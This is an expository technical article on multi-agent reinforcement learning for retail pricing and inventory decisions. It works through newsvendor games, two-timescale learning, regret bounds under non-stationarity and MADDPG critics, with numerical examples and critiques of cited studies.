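| Price | Units sold | Revenue | Units left | Disposal cost | Profit | Profit after a rival's cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 100 | 500 | 40 | 120 | 380 | 220 |
| 4.00 | 120 | 480 | 20 | 60 | 420 | 280 |
| 3.50 | 130 | 455 | 10 | 30 | 425 | 295 |
| 3.00 | 140 | 420 | 0 | 0 | 420 | 300 |
| 2.00 | 140 | 280 | 0 | 0 | 280 | 280 |

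Revenue is highest at a price of 5, but the shop must lower the price to 3 to sell all its stock. Profit is highest at 3.5, where the shop throws ten units away. Cutting the price to 3 would bring in 30 from those ten units and save 30 in disposal, but the shop would earn 0.50 less on each of the other 130, a loss of 65.

If a rival cuts its price and weekly demand falls to $90-10p$, the best price drops to 3, and even then 20 units are left. A program that had correctly learned to expect 425 at a price of 3.5 would now earn 295 at that price.

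### Does the conflict unsettle a single learner?

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dual-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing and Replenishment* that a single learning program cannot coordinate pricing and inventory management, because pricing is meant to achieve high prices while inventory management is meant to clear stock through low ones. They report that a single-agent program they tried converged at a fifth of the speed of their own two-agent method.

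The theoretical part of this argument is weak. The shop in the example has one score, profit, which already includes the disposal cost. A program that receives this score faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose state is the number of units and weeks left. Its environment is stationary as long as demand stays the same. The trade-off between margin and clearance only explains why profit peaks at an intermediate price. Slow learning is a real problem, but it is separate from non-stationarity.

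A seller's problem can remain stationary even when demand changes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a simulated retailer that has 20 periods to sell 30 perishable units and loses $2 on each unit that spoils. Demand switches between four levels, the strongest more than five times the weakest. The program observes the current level along with its stock and the time left, so the changes are part of a fixed process. The optimal policy lowers prices near the deadline if stock is still high. A single policy can balance revenue against spoilage because it can set a different price in each state.

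Han, Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Price and Stock Under Contextual and Censored Demand*, provide stronger evidence, because their single learner chooses the stock level too. For any price $p$, the best stock level is expected demand plus a safety margin, large enough to cover demand in a fraction

$$\frac{b+p}{b+p+h}$$

of periods. Here $b$ is the penalty for each lost sale and $h$ the cost of holding an unsold unit. With $b=h=1$, the fraction is 86% at a price of 5 and 90% at a price of 8. A higher price reduces demand but makes each lost sale more expensive, so the seller has to work out price and stock together.

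A shop that sells out does not learn how many more customers would have bought, a problem known as censored demand. Han and colleagues' program therefore begins with a period of random prices and ample stock. It then estimates the demand curve by least squares and from then on uses the price and stock level that look best under that estimate.

The seller's regret is the total profit it loses compared with a seller that knew demand from the start. Over $T$ periods, regret grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ if profit is strongly concave in price, meaning that it curves down on both sides of a single peak, and to $T^{2/3}$ in general. The average loss per period shrinks towards zero in both cases, but more slowly in the second. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is 0.010 after 10,000 periods in the first case and 0.046 in the second.

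Han and colleagues' guarantees require the seller to know what family of curves demand belongs to, and they require customers to respond to prices in the same way throughout. *Nonparametric Contextual Pricing and Inventory Learning under Censored Demand* (2026) relaxes the first requirement and finds that a seller can still use censored sales to set price and stock together. A rival that kept learning would violate the second, and a program that had stopped exploring would keep using an outdated demand curve.

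### Late costs and badly chosen weights

A single learner can still have serious trouble with this task, for instance because the cost of leftover stock comes later. If the shop's program maximized only the current week's profit, it would charge 5 in the first week and sell 50 units. In the second week it would face the disposal cost, charge 3.5 and end with 25 units to throw away. Its total profit would be 402.5 instead of 425. A program that maximizes profit over both weeks has to learn what leftover stock costs in week two before it can value week-one prices correctly.

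*Deep Learning for Perishable Inventory Systems with Human Knowledge* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning with delayed costs can be unstable and need a lot of data when it learns only from historical records. It proposes charging each order immediately with the future costs it causes. The same idea works for the shop's prices. Total profit is $(p+3)$ for every unit sold, minus a constant 420, so the firm can credit the program with an extra 3 at each sale. Even a program that ignored the future would then charge 3.5 in both weeks. This shortcut requires surplus stock, because otherwise the shop might sell a unit today that it could have sold at a better price next week.

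Delivery times cause a related difficulty. When a shelf holds 20 units, the right order depends on whether 100 more will arrive tomorrow or nothing is on its way. If the program observes only the shelf, the process is no longer Markov. In *Closing the Loop*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025) recommend adding orders in transit to the state or using a neural network with a memory of past periods.

Designers can also get the reward wrong. Suppose the shop's manager does not know the disposal cost and subtracts a hand-picked weight $w$ from the reward for each unsold unit. The program will then learn to charge $(10-w)/2$ or 3, whichever is higher, because it already sells everything at 3.

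| Weight on each unsold unit | Price learned | True profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 380 |
| 1 | 4.50 | 405 |
| 3 (correct) | 3.50 | 425 |
| 4 or more | 3.00 | 420 |

In this shop, a weight that is too low costs much more than one that is too high. Any fixed weight gives the program a stationary problem, so it can settle on the wrong price as steadily as on the right one. But if the manager raises the weight from 1 to 3 during training, the best price moves from 4.5 to 3.5 even though no customer has changed, so the firm itself has made the problem non-stationary.

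Wang, Wang and Sobey (2025), in *Collaborating in a competitive world*, show that extreme weights and the division of control can both greatly affect how much stock a retailer holds. In their simulation, a factory supplies a retailer, and both set prices and order quantities. The retailer pays 0.2 per period to hold a unit and 140 for each unit it is short, although it can never charge more than 6. When one policy controlled both companies and demand was high, the retailer kept an average of 18.91 units in a store with room for 19. It paid a small penalty for overfilling the store almost every day, but running out would have cost much more. When each company had its own policy, the retailer held 11.1 units on average under the same costs and occasionally ran out.

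### A ridge in the profit surface

A program that adjusts price and stock one at a time can get stuck because the two interact. Suppose the shop now orders fresh stock every week at 2 per unit and still pays 3 to dispose of leftovers. Its best plan is to order 40 units and charge 6, for a weekly profit of $40\times(6-2)=160$.

If the shop orders 50 units and charges 5, it earns 150. Raising the price alone leaves units unsold, and lowering it alone brings in less money for the same 50 units. Ordering one unit fewer loses a profitable sale, and ordering one more adds a unit that nobody buys. Changing either the price or the stock alone therefore lowers profit, but if the shop orders 49 units and charges 5.10, it earns 151.9. Profit has a sharp ridge that runs diagonally across the combinations of price and stock, so the shop must change both together to earn more. The ridge is this sharp only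 because demand in the example is certain, and random demand would round it off.

A function is concave if its value halfway between any two points is at least the average of its values at those points. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, expected profit in a single period with random demand is concave in price for a given stock level and concave in stock for a given price, but not concave in both together. The shop shows the same pattern. It earns nothing with 20 units at a price of 2, and 160 with 40 units at a price of 6. Halfway between, with 30 units at a price of 4, it earns 60, less than the average of 80.

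Older theory obtained joint concavity by assuming that revenue depends on how much customers want to buy, even if the shop has run out, and that random variation enters demand in a simple form. Zheng and colleagues show that dropping either assumption can destroy joint concavity. The surface may then have several local peaks, and a method that climbs from one starting point may stop at a peak that is not the highest.

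A single learner that tries prices and orders in combination can move along the ridge, which is a reason to doubt that the job needs two learners. But a single learner has many more actions to choose from. With 15 prices and 20 order sizes, it has 300 actions for one product and 90,000 for two. If two learners split the job for one product, the one that sets the price has 15 actions and the one that sets the order size has 20.

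### Two learners inside one firm

In many firms, different departments set prices and place orders, which is another reason to split the job. Suppose the shop uses two programs. Each Monday the ordering program stocks the shelf, and the pricing program then observes the stock and sets the week's price. The pricing program's reward is revenue minus 3 for each unit left over. The ordering program has a volume target, so it gains one point for each unit sold and loses one for each unit left over.

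Early in training, the pricing program charges 6 regardless of stock. Later it learns to cut the price just enough to sell all the stock, but never below 3.5, because at that price disposing of what is left costs less than cutting the price further.

| Units ordered | Ordering reward while the price stays at 6 | Price after the pricing program has learned | Ordering reward then | Firm's profit then |
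|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 6.00 | 40 | 160 |
| 50 | 30 | 5.00 | 50 | 150 |
| 60 | 20 | 4.00 | 60 | 120 |
| 65 | 15 | 3.50 | 65 | 97.5 |
| 70 | 10 | 3.50 | 60 | 72.5 |

The ordering program's best response rises from 40 units to 65 because the pricing program, which is part of its environment, has changed. Customers behave the same throughout, and the shop has no rivals. The shop ends up buying too much and selling it too cheaply, and its profit falls by 39%.

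If the firm rewards both programs with its total profit, the bad incentive disappears and the best order returns to 40. But each program's environment still changes during training as the other program learns. An order of 50 earns the firm 110 while the price stays at 6, and 150 once the pricing program has learned to respond.

*Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations* (2026) uses separate rewards for replenishment and pricing in a used-car simulation. The replenishment policy receives each period's profit as its reward. The pricing policy receives a reward each time a customer arrives, based on the margin and on weighted terms for excess stock and stockouts. These terms discourage it from holding out for high-margin sales while cars pile up, and from pricing too aggressively when cars are scarce. The weights therefore partly determine how well the two policies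 work together.

Another approach is to design the pricing program for stock levels that it cannot control. In *Optimal Nonparametric Dynamic Pricing with Censored Demand and Adversarial Inventory* (2026), the program observes the stock before it chooses a price, and the stock may depend on past sales. A pricing program is in this situation when the seller's separate ordering program is still learning.

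Whether one policy or two works better may also depend on the learning algorithm. Wang and colleagues compared both arrangements in their supply chain with two standard deep-learning algorithms. Under high demand, soft actor-critic, which can reuse old experience, earned 2,406 per episode with a single policy and 1,891 with separate policies. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from fresh experience and limits the size of each policy change, earned 1,271 with a single policy and 1,754 with separate ones. Under low demand, the single policy did better. The test is only a rough guide to two departments of one firm, because its two companies are trading partners with partly opposed interests. It is still evidence against a general rule that a single learner fails when it has several conflicting decisions to make.

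### Learning at two speeds

Two learners can disrupt each other less if one learns much more slowly. The faster learner then has time to adjust to a nearly fixed environment, while the slower one responds to a partner that has already adapted to it. Researchers call this two-timescale learning.

For a single period, Zheng and colleagues write the updates of price $p$ and stock $x$ as

$$p_{k+1}=p_k+\alpha_k\,\hat g_k,\qquad x_{k+1}=x_k+\beta_k\,\hat h_k,\qquad \frac{\beta_k}{\alpha_k}\to 0$$

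$\hat g_k$ and $\hat h_k$ are noisy estimates of how much profit would change with a slightly higher price and a slightly larger stock, respectively. The step sizes $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ both shrink, but $\beta_k$ shrinks faster. For example, with $\alpha_k=k^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_k=k^{-1}$, the price step size is 100 times the stock step size by update 100,000.

For a given stock level, profit is concave in price, so the price settles close to its best value for the current stock and tracks it as stock slowly changes. Zheng and colleagues prove that price and stock converge to a point where the estimated change in each is zero on average. The proof assumes fixed customer behaviour, and the point may be only a local maximum of profit. In their numerical example, the method settled at a price of 55 and a stock of 5 units. Average demand at that price is about 3.3 units, so five units cover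 demand in 88% of periods.

Jiang and colleagues apply the same principle to a firm in which one agent orders stock and the other recommends products to customers. Progress is slow if both agents learn slowly, and they can overshoot and oscillate if both learn fast. For a single period, Jiang and colleagues prove that the agents' policies converge, but they prove convergence to the best overall solution only if profit is strictly concave in the recommendations. For longer problems, they show only that the policies approach a set that may contain several equilibria.

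Zheng and colleagues assign the faster learning rate to the decision the firm makes more often, usually the price. Jiang and colleagues instead assign it to the decision that is easier to learn, which in their case is the order, because recommending one product changes demand for the others. These rules can conflict for a shop that changes prices every hour and orders once a week. The first rule would make the shop learn faster about prices than about orders, but the second might do the reverse if customers' responses were hard to learn.

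In Jiang and colleagues' simulations, agents with different speeds learned faster and more steadily than agents with the same speed. Standard single-agent methods sometimes failed entirely as the problem grew. These failures are a better reason to split the job than the conflict between aims, because Jiang and colleagues attribute the single agent's difficulties largely to the number of network parameters it has to learn.

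### The dual-agent study

For problems with many periods, Zheng and colleagues combine two learning speeds with deep reinforcement learning. One agent sets the price and the other sets the order quantity. Each agent has a neural network with a memory of recent periods and learns its own policy through a version of PPO. Training is centralised, with a shared network that estimates the value of the whole situation. The faster agent updates after every simulated episode and the slower one after only some of them, and the gap is meant to widen as training goes on.

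Both agents receive the same reward, the firm's profit after ordering, holding and shortage costs. Zheng and colleagues cite opposed aims as their reason for using two agents, but the shared reward means that the agents in their design don't have opposed aims. Each agent's learning still changes the other's environment.

The competitor affects the firm through demand. The number of buyers in each period is random, and its average depends on whether the firm is cheaper than its competitor, the gap between the two prices, their average level and a reference price based on past market prices. Earlier researchers had fitted this demand model to Amazon data. The competitor follows a fixed rule, much like the myoptimal pricebots, so it adds no non-stationarity. It slightly undercuts the firm until it reaches the lowest allowed price, then jumps back to the highest. Zheng and colleagues also tried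 a competitor that picks prices at random and found that the change had a negligible effect. Neither competitor learns, so their results give little evidence of how the method would perform against one that does.

They compare the two agents with three hand-designed rules:

- The base-stock list-price rule refills the shelf to a target level and lowers the price when stock exceeds it.
- The $(s,S,p)$ rule waits until stock falls below $s$, then refills to $S$, and also charges less when stock is high.
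- The "Myopic" rule sets the price from current stock without planning far ahead, and orders up to a target that takes account of deliveries on the way.

In the simulated market, orders took three periods to arrive. The two agents earned more than every rule, whether customers waited for sold-out goods or went elsewhere, and with or without a fixed cost per order.

| Test | Gain over Myopic | Gain over base-stock list-price |
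|---|---|---|
| Simulated market, customers wait | 40% | 1,168% |
| Simulated market, customers leave | 28% | 631% |
| Three real products, no fixed order cost | 197% | 294% |
| Three related products together, no fixed order cost | 208% | 198% |

The $(s,S,p)$ rule lost money in the simulated market, so Zheng and colleagues give no percentage for it. Gains above 1,000% are that large mostly because the comparison rule earned very little. The base-stock list-price and $(s,S,p)$ rules are optimal under assumptions about demand that this market violates, so the gains of 28% and 40% over the Myopic rule are more informative.

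The last two rows use sales records from Saudi Arabia for 2017 and 2018. Zheng and colleagues trained a model to predict demand from a product's price, brand, category and past sales, along with the date and customers' clicks, and then used its predictions to train the agents. For the related products they used six agents, two per product, all rewarded with total profit. The listed inputs do not include competitors' prices, so the tests with the largest gains over the Myopic rule do not explicitly model competition.

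Comparisons with hand-designed rules also cannot show why the method works, because the agents learned from many simulated episodes and their networks could respond to more information than the rules use. Isolating the benefit of splitting the job would require a comparison with a single learner that has a similar network, the same reward and the same amount of training. A comparison with two agents that learn at the same speed as each other would be needed to isolate the benefit of using two speeds. The remark about a single agent's slower convergence only begins to address whether splitting the job helps.

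### An earlier study with two learning retailers

Nearly a decade earlier, Dogan and Güner (2015), in *A reinforcement learning approach to competitive ordering and pricing problem*, had let competing retailers learn to set prices and orders at the same time. The retailers face uncertain demand and compete for the same customers over an unlimited number of periods. In each period, the retailer that offers the customer the highest utility wins. Utility depends mainly on price and partly on chance, so a cheaper retailer can still lose a sale. Dogan and Güner used simulation because standard analytical methods could not handle competition, uncertainty and simultaneous decisions together.

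Dogan and Güner studied three scenarios to examine both the effects of competition and the performance of the learning method. In the first, a single learning retailer has the market to itself, which provides a stationary reference case. In the second, it competes with a retailer that adjusts its prices and orders by preset adaptive policies. In the third, both retailers use reinforcement learning and adapt to each other, which cannot happen with the fixed competitor in Zheng and colleagues' study. A later study, *Joint pricing and inventory management in a competitive market using reinforcement learning* (2023), added delivery delays and lost sales to a competitive market and used reinforcement learning to set prices.

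Learning retailers that hold stock affect each other through their inventories as well as their prices. If one retailer cuts its price, the other loses customers after it has ordered stock for them. In the two-week example, losing ten customers a week lowered the shop's best price from 3.5 to 3 and raised its leftover stock at the best price from 10 units to 20. If the rival also has surplus stock, the shop's lower price gives the rival a reason to cut its own price again. Each retailer's ordering policy then has to adapt to prices that depend partly on the other's unsold stock.

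## Firms that compete only through how much they stock

Retailers that choose both prices and order quantities can disrupt each other's learning through either choice. The problem is simpler for goods such as newspapers, where the publisher sets the price and each shop decides only how many copies to buy. One shop then affects another only when it runs out and its customers go elsewhere. In simulations of this market, programs that learn at the same time settle on stable order quantities, and mathematics can partly explain why.

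### Ordering before demand is known

A kiosk buys newspapers every morning for 2 each, sells them for 5 and throws away what remains in the evening. Daily demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The kiosk loses a margin of 3 on every customer it turns away and 2 on every unsold paper. Operations researchers call the choice of how many papers to order the newsvendor problem.

The kiosk should enlarge its order until the last paper earns, on average, exactly what it costs. That paper brings in 5 only on days when demand is high enough to reach it, so the kiosk should stop when the chance of selling it has dropped to 2/5. For a unit cost $c$, a price $s$ and random demand $D$, the best order $Q^*$ satisfies

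$$P(D\le Q^*)=\frac{s-c}{s}$$

The fraction on the right is the critical ratio. Here it is 0.6, so the kiosk should order 60 papers. This is ten more than average demand because a lost sale costs more than an unsold paper. The kiosk's expected profit is then 90 a day, compared with 87.5 if it ordered 50 or 70 papers.

This order is best only while demand keeps the same distribution, and a competitor can change that.

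### When one kiosk runs out

A second kiosk, B, opens across the square from the first, A. It has the same costs as A and its own customers, whose number varies independently of A's. Anyone who finds one kiosk sold out walks to the other. Parlar analysed this game in 1988, and *Game Theory in Supply Chain Analysis* (Cachon and Netessine, 2012) uses it as a running example.

The critical ratio still gives A's best order, but A must apply it to its total demand, which includes the customers B turns away. With the numbers above, A's best response is

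$$Q_A=60+\frac{(100-Q_B)^2}{200}$$

as long as B orders at least 11 papers. The second term is A's allowance for B's overflow. Suppose B starts with a very small order of 20, and the kiosks then take turns choosing their best response:

| Turn | Kiosk | Rival's order | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20.0 | 92.0 |
| 2 | B | 92.0 | 60.3 |
| 3 | A | 60.3 | 67.9 |
| 4 | B | 67.9 | 65.2 |
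| 5 | A | 65.2 | 66.1 |
| 6 | B | 66.1 | 65.8 |

The orders converge to the Nash equilibrium, where each kiosk orders 65.8 papers, because each kiosk reacts only weakly to the other. An extra paper at B takes a customer from A only on days when B would otherwise have sold out, so it lowers A's best order by exactly the probability of that event. Near the equilibrium this probability is 34%, so each turn removes about two thirds of the remaining error.

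Cachon and Netessine show that in this game a firm always reduces its order by less than one unit when its rival adds one. The game therefore has a single equilibrium, and firms that take turns best-responding reach it from any starting point. The shopbot price war never ended because a seller's best response jumped from a very low price back to 0.5. Best responses can also jump in stocking games, and Cachon and Netessine warn that the best-response curves may not cross if retailers sell the same stock at two different prices.

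A single owner would stock 55.3 papers at each kiosk and earn 109.6 per kiosk, compared with 105.0 in equilibrium. But if B ordered 55.3, A could order 70 and earn 115.0, while B's profit would drop to 99.6. Overstocking is the counterpart of undercutting in a price game, and colluding kiosks would stock too few papers.

Mahajan and van Ryzin (2001), in *Inventory Competition under Dynamic Consumer Choice*, prove that this bias towards overstocking holds for any number of firms when customers choose from what is still in stock. With many identical firms, overstocking drives profits towards zero. They also propose an algorithm for computing the equilibrium but do not prove that it converges.

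### A condition that makes small steps converge

The kiosks in the table knew the demand distribution and each other's orders. A learning program usually knows neither, and shifts its order gradually in whichever direction seems to raise profit. What matters for such a program is its marginal profit, the expected gain from ordering one more paper. For A it is

$$m_A=3-\frac{Q_A}{20}+\frac{(100-Q_B)^2}{4000}$$

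and B's formula is the same with the roles reversed.

Köck, Pieroth and Bichler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Finds Bayes–Nash Equilibrium in Competitive Newsvendor Problems*, study two retailers with uniform demand, a common selling price and spillover from stockouts. They prove that marginal profits in this game are strictly monotone. For any two different pairs of orders, $y$ and $y'$,

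$$\sum_i \bigl(m_i(y)-m_i(y')\bigr)\,(y_i-y'_i)<0$$

Roughly, a retailer's marginal profit falls as its own stock rises, and this effect outweighs that of the other retailer's stock.

The condition is easiest to interpret if $y'$ is the equilibrium, where both marginal profits are zero. Suppose A orders 50 papers and B orders 70. A's marginal profit is 0.725, so A raises its order towards the equilibrium level of 65.8. B's is 0.125, so B also raises its order, although it is already above 65.8, because A is turning away so many customers. B moves away from the equilibrium more slowly than A approaches it, so the pair gets closer to it overall. Strict monotonicity ensures that this happens from every starting point, provided that the steps are small and follow the true marginal profits. It also rules out a second equilibrium, because the sum in the condition would be zero if $y$ and $y'$ were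 both equilibria. In rock-paper-scissors the sum is always zero, and players who follow their marginal payoffs circle around the equilibrium without approaching it.

The proof also covers retailers that keep their costs private. A strategy is then a rule that gives an order for each cost the retailer might have. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, each order maximizes the retailer's profit averaged over the rival's possible costs, given the rival's rule. Suppose each kiosk pays either 1.5 or 2.5 per paper with equal probability. If costs were public, a high-cost kiosk would order 58.6 papers against another high-cost kiosk and 51.7 against a low-cost one. With private costs, it orders 56.2 in either case.

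Finding a point where no firm can gain by slightly changing its order is a variational inequality problem, and there are methods that provably solve such problems when they are monotone. The extragradient method, for example, takes a trial step, measures the marginal profits there, and uses them to take the real step from the original position. Strict monotonicity guarantees that such methods find the equilibrium of the stocking game. But they require every firm's marginal profit at the same trial point, and competing firms would have to estimate these from their own sales.

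### What the deep learners did

Köck and colleagues then tested learners that no such theorem covers. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train independent agents in self-play, each against the other's current policy. The agents converged quickly in every setting tested, including those with symmetric and asymmetric retailers and with public and private costs.

Orders can settle away from equilibrium, so Köck and colleagues checked the result by comparing the learned policies with best responses. If both kiosks had stopped at 60 papers, each would earn 108.7, more than in equilibrium. But with B's order held at 60, A could earn 110.3 by ordering 68, so the pair of orders would fail the check. The difference in profit is only 1.5%, although A's order is 12% too low, because profit is nearly flat around its peak. A check based on profit therefore needs a tight tolerance if the orders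 matter.

The uniqueness of the equilibrium and the convergence of variational-inequality methods are theorems. The convergence of PPO is an experimental finding, although the public summary of *Deep Reinforcement Learning Finds Bayes-Nash Equilibrium in Competitive Newsvendor Problems* presents reliable discovery by learning agents as part of the theoretical result. Unlike the methods in the theorem, PPO uses random sales to estimate the effect of a change, limits the size of its steps, and adjusts the weights of a neural network. These weights affect orders only indirectly, so a game can be monotone in the orders without being monotone in the weights.

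Strict monotonicity probably explains much of PPO's success here, but learners can converge without it. *Beyond Monotonicity* (Bichler et al., 2025) shows that standard auctions lack this property and several weaker versions of it, yet gradient-based learners still reached the equilibrium in the paper's experiments.

### A rival that changes slowly

Another branch of theory limits how much the environment changes instead of making assumptions about the game. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, measure this change with a variation budget $V$. For each pair of consecutive episodes, they add the largest change in expected reward for any state and action to the largest change in the transition probabilities. $V$ is the sum of these totals over the whole run.

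RestartQ-UCB is a form of Q-learning that discards its estimates at scheduled intervals and starts again. After each restart it assigns every action an optimistic value, so it tries each one until the evidence lowers that value. Frequent restarts remove outdated evidence sooner but force the algorithm to relearn more often. In a simulated task with abrupt changes, RestartQ-UCB earned 1.36 times as much as the same algorithm without restarts.

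Mao and colleagues measure dynamic regret, in which the benchmark is the best policy for each separate episode. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

$$(n_s\,n_a\,V)^{1/3}\,H\,T^{2/3}$$

where $n_s$ and $n_a$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the length of an episode and $T$ is the total number of periods. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If $V$ stays fixed, the average loss per period shrinks towards zero. If $V$ grows in proportion to $T$, the bound on the average loss never shrinks.

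The kiosk example shows how much the rival's pace matters. Suppose A can order from 0 to 100 papers, and its daily profit, which can range from −200 to 300, is rescaled to between 0 and 1. If B changes its order from 60 to 68, A's expected profit changes by at most 0.024 on this scale.

| B's behaviour over 10,000 days | Variation budget | Bound on A's average daily loss |
|---|---|---|
| Switches between 60 and 68 ten times | 0.24 | 0.13 |
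| Switches every day | 236 | 1.3 |

The second bound is uninformative, since A cannot lose more than 1 a day. Even the first is equivalent to losing 67 a day in money, when the kiosk earns about 105. That figure would fall to 14 only after a million days with the same ten switches. The theorem therefore describes how losses shrink in the long run and is of little use for forecasting a firm's profit.

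It is also a worst-case result, which makes it far too pessimistic for this game. If B switched every day, A could always order 66.6 papers and lose about 0.05 a day in money. The variation budget counts every change in A's profits, including changes that barely affect which order is best.

A firm would rarely know the variation budget in advance, because the budget depends on what its rivals will do. Mao and colleagues offer a second version of the algorithm that tries different restart schedules and favours those that earn more. Its regret has an extra term that grows as $T^{3/4}$, so the average loss shrinks more slowly.

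### Teams and successive products

In the multi-agent application, Mao and colleagues control one of two agents, which cannot see the other's actions. The other agent follows its own learning rule. If the number of changes in that agent's policy grows no faster than $T^\beta$, with $\beta$ below 1, the regret grows no faster than $T^{(\beta+2)/3}$. With $\beta=0.5$, halving the bound on the average regret takes 64 times as long.

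Mao and colleagues show that when two agents share one reward, their average reward approaches at least a certain fraction of the best possible if the partner's mistakes do only limited damage. Competing firms have no shared reward, so this result does not apply to them. The regret bound for a single agent is more relevant to competition, but it takes the rival's sequence of policies as given, so it does not account for how the rival would have responded if the firm had acted differently.

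In the inventory application, a single seller with no competitors stocks a series of related products, such as successive iPhone models, and treats each product's sales life as one episode. The variation budget measures how much demand differs from one product to the next, while demand can change freely within a product's life. The seller can therefore use what it learned from an earlier model without assuming that the new one will sell the same way.

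When demand is censored, the seller cannot calculate its true reward, because the reward includes a penalty for each lost sale and the seller does not observe lost sales. The algorithm therefore adds that period's demand, multiplied by the penalty per lost sale, to the reward for every possible order. The unobserved part of demand cancels out, so the seller can calculate the new reward from its sales alone. Because the added amount is the same for every order, it does not change the ranking of orders or the regret.

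### When both firms learn at full speed

If B updates its policy substantially in every period, A's variation budget grows in proportion to time, and the regret bound no longer guarantees that A's average loss will shrink. If both firms used restarts, the problem could get worse. Each time A discarded its estimates and tried the full range of orders again, B's environment would change sharply, and B's restarts would likewise disrupt A's. Mao and colleagues cite an earlier result that low regret against an arbitrarily changing opponent is computationally hard to achieve.

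A rival that learns quickly at first may still use up little of the budget if its changes become smaller over time. If B moved its order by $1/k$ papers in period $k$, it would move by less than ten papers in total over 10,000 periods. But A can rely on this only if it knows that B will settle, and B's behaviour depends on A's.

In the stocking game, strict monotonicity breaks this circle. Marginal profits lead the two firms towards the equilibrium, so neither firm has to be slow or nearly finished with learning. Non-stationarity removes the general guarantee that learning will converge, but a particular game's structure can still guarantee convergence for suitable methods. PPO's results suggest that ordinary learners can benefit from that structure too.

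The result depends on what the firms can decide and remember. In Köck and colleagues' model, a strategy is an order for a single selling season, so it cannot include a threat to flood the market next season if the rival overstocks this season. Repeated play with memory allows such threats, even when firms choose quantities instead of prices. In a Cournot game, firms choose how much to produce, and the market price falls as total output rises. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning In Cournot Games* (Shi and Zhang, 2020) proves that policy-gradient learning converges to the Nash equilibrium in concave games of this kind if there are two firms or the price falls linearly with output. Yet *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) cites experiments from 2005 and 2008 in which reinforcement learners in repeated Cournot games learned to collude.

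Adding prices can also remove the fixed point that made the kiosks' problem easy. In *Newsvendor Decisions under Stochastic and Strategic Uncertainties* (2025), two newsvendors choose both price and stock, and each draws its price at random in equilibrium, so the learners have no single price to settle on. When firms compete only on price, learners may settle on prices above the competitive level. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, researchers still lack a comprehensive theory of which algorithms reach a Nash equilibrium in which games.

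## Retail simulations that compare multi-agent methods

The theorems about the stocking game do not cover a typical retail market, where sellers set prices month after month. For such markets, researchers build simulations from real sales records and compare several learning methods in them. The methods differ mainly in how much information about rivals each seller's program receives during training. Two of the three methods that used such information earned more than independent learners in a 2026 comparison, but independent learners earned the most in a 2025 comparison. Neither study shows whether the sellers competed.

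### Critics that take every seller's price as an input

Most of these methods split a seller's program into two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which turns what the seller observes into a price. The critic estimates the profit that will follow. The seller needs the critic only to train the actor and can discard it after training.

Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is the simplest of these methods. Its actor returns one exact price instead of a probability for each price on a list. Training adjusts the actor toward a slightly higher or lower price, whichever would raise the critic's estimate. DDPG explores by adding random noise to the price, and it trains the actor and critic networks from a replay buffer.

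In independent DDPG, each seller's critic takes only that seller's observation and price as inputs. In the three-price market, seller A's critic must combine the three possible profits at a price of 1.70 into one average, and the correct average changes whenever seller B changes its policy.

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, proposed multi-agent DDPG (MADDPG), which keeps DDPG's actors but gives the critics more inputs. Seller $i$'s critic becomes $Q_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_N)$, where $s$ can contain all sellers' observations and $a_1,\dots,a_N$ are all their prices. Each seller has its own critic, so the sellers' rewards can conflict. Each actor still uses only its own seller's observations, so it can set prices without the critics after training.

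If only the current period matters, this solves the critic's problem completely. In the three-price market, the critic has nine values to learn, one for each pair of prices. The value of charging 1.70 against 1.93 is 0.412 no matter how often B charges 1.93.

In *Non-stationarity in multiagent reinforcement learning in electricity market simulation*, Renshaw-Whitman, Zobernig and colleagues (2024) simulated a one-period market in which the power company that offers the lowest price serves all demand. They measured each company's "optimality deficit", the extra profit it could expect from a best response to its rival. A company using DDPG had a deficit near zero as a monopolist or against a rival with a fixed price. When two companies learned together, the deficit was much larger with DDPG than with MADDPG, although each result comes from only three runs.

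Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues also prove that the estimates of a joint critic in table form converge to the true profits, provided that every combination of actions with a wrong estimate keeps occurring. The proof covers only the estimates, although they present it as a guarantee that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium. Players with perfect estimates can still cycle through strategies without settling, as in rock-paper-scissors.

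### Rivals' future policies

Over many periods, a joint critic has to estimate more than today's profit. Writing $a$ for all sellers' prices together, the value it should learn is

$$Q_i(s,a)=r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi_1(a_1'\mid s')\cdots\pi_N(a_N'\mid s')\,Q_i(s',a')$$

Lowe and colleagues justify the joint critic by noting that $P(s'\mid s,a)$ does not depend on anyone's policy. The survey *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes that each agent therefore perceives the environment as stationary. This holds for $r_i$ and $P$, which describe customers and the rules of the market. But the formula also contains the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$ that the sellers will follow from the next period on, and these change as the sellers learn.

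Suppose A charges 1.70, B charges 1.93, and the discount factor is 0.95. If both keep these prices forever, the pair is worth $20\times0.412=8.24$ to A. Now suppose B learns to respond to any price cut by permanently charging 1.47, and A then also charges 1.47. The original pair is now worth $0.412+19\times0.222=4.63$ to A. The critic receives the same inputs in both cases, but its correct output is 44% lower in the second.

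MADDPG partly allows for this. To update seller $i$'s critic, it uses the target

$$y=r_i+\gamma\,Q_i'(s',a_1',\dots,a_N')$$

where each $a_j'$ is the price that seller $j$'s recent policy would choose in the next state, and $Q_i'$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. The estimates can therefore follow B's new policy once B has adopted it. They do not anticipate what B will learn next.

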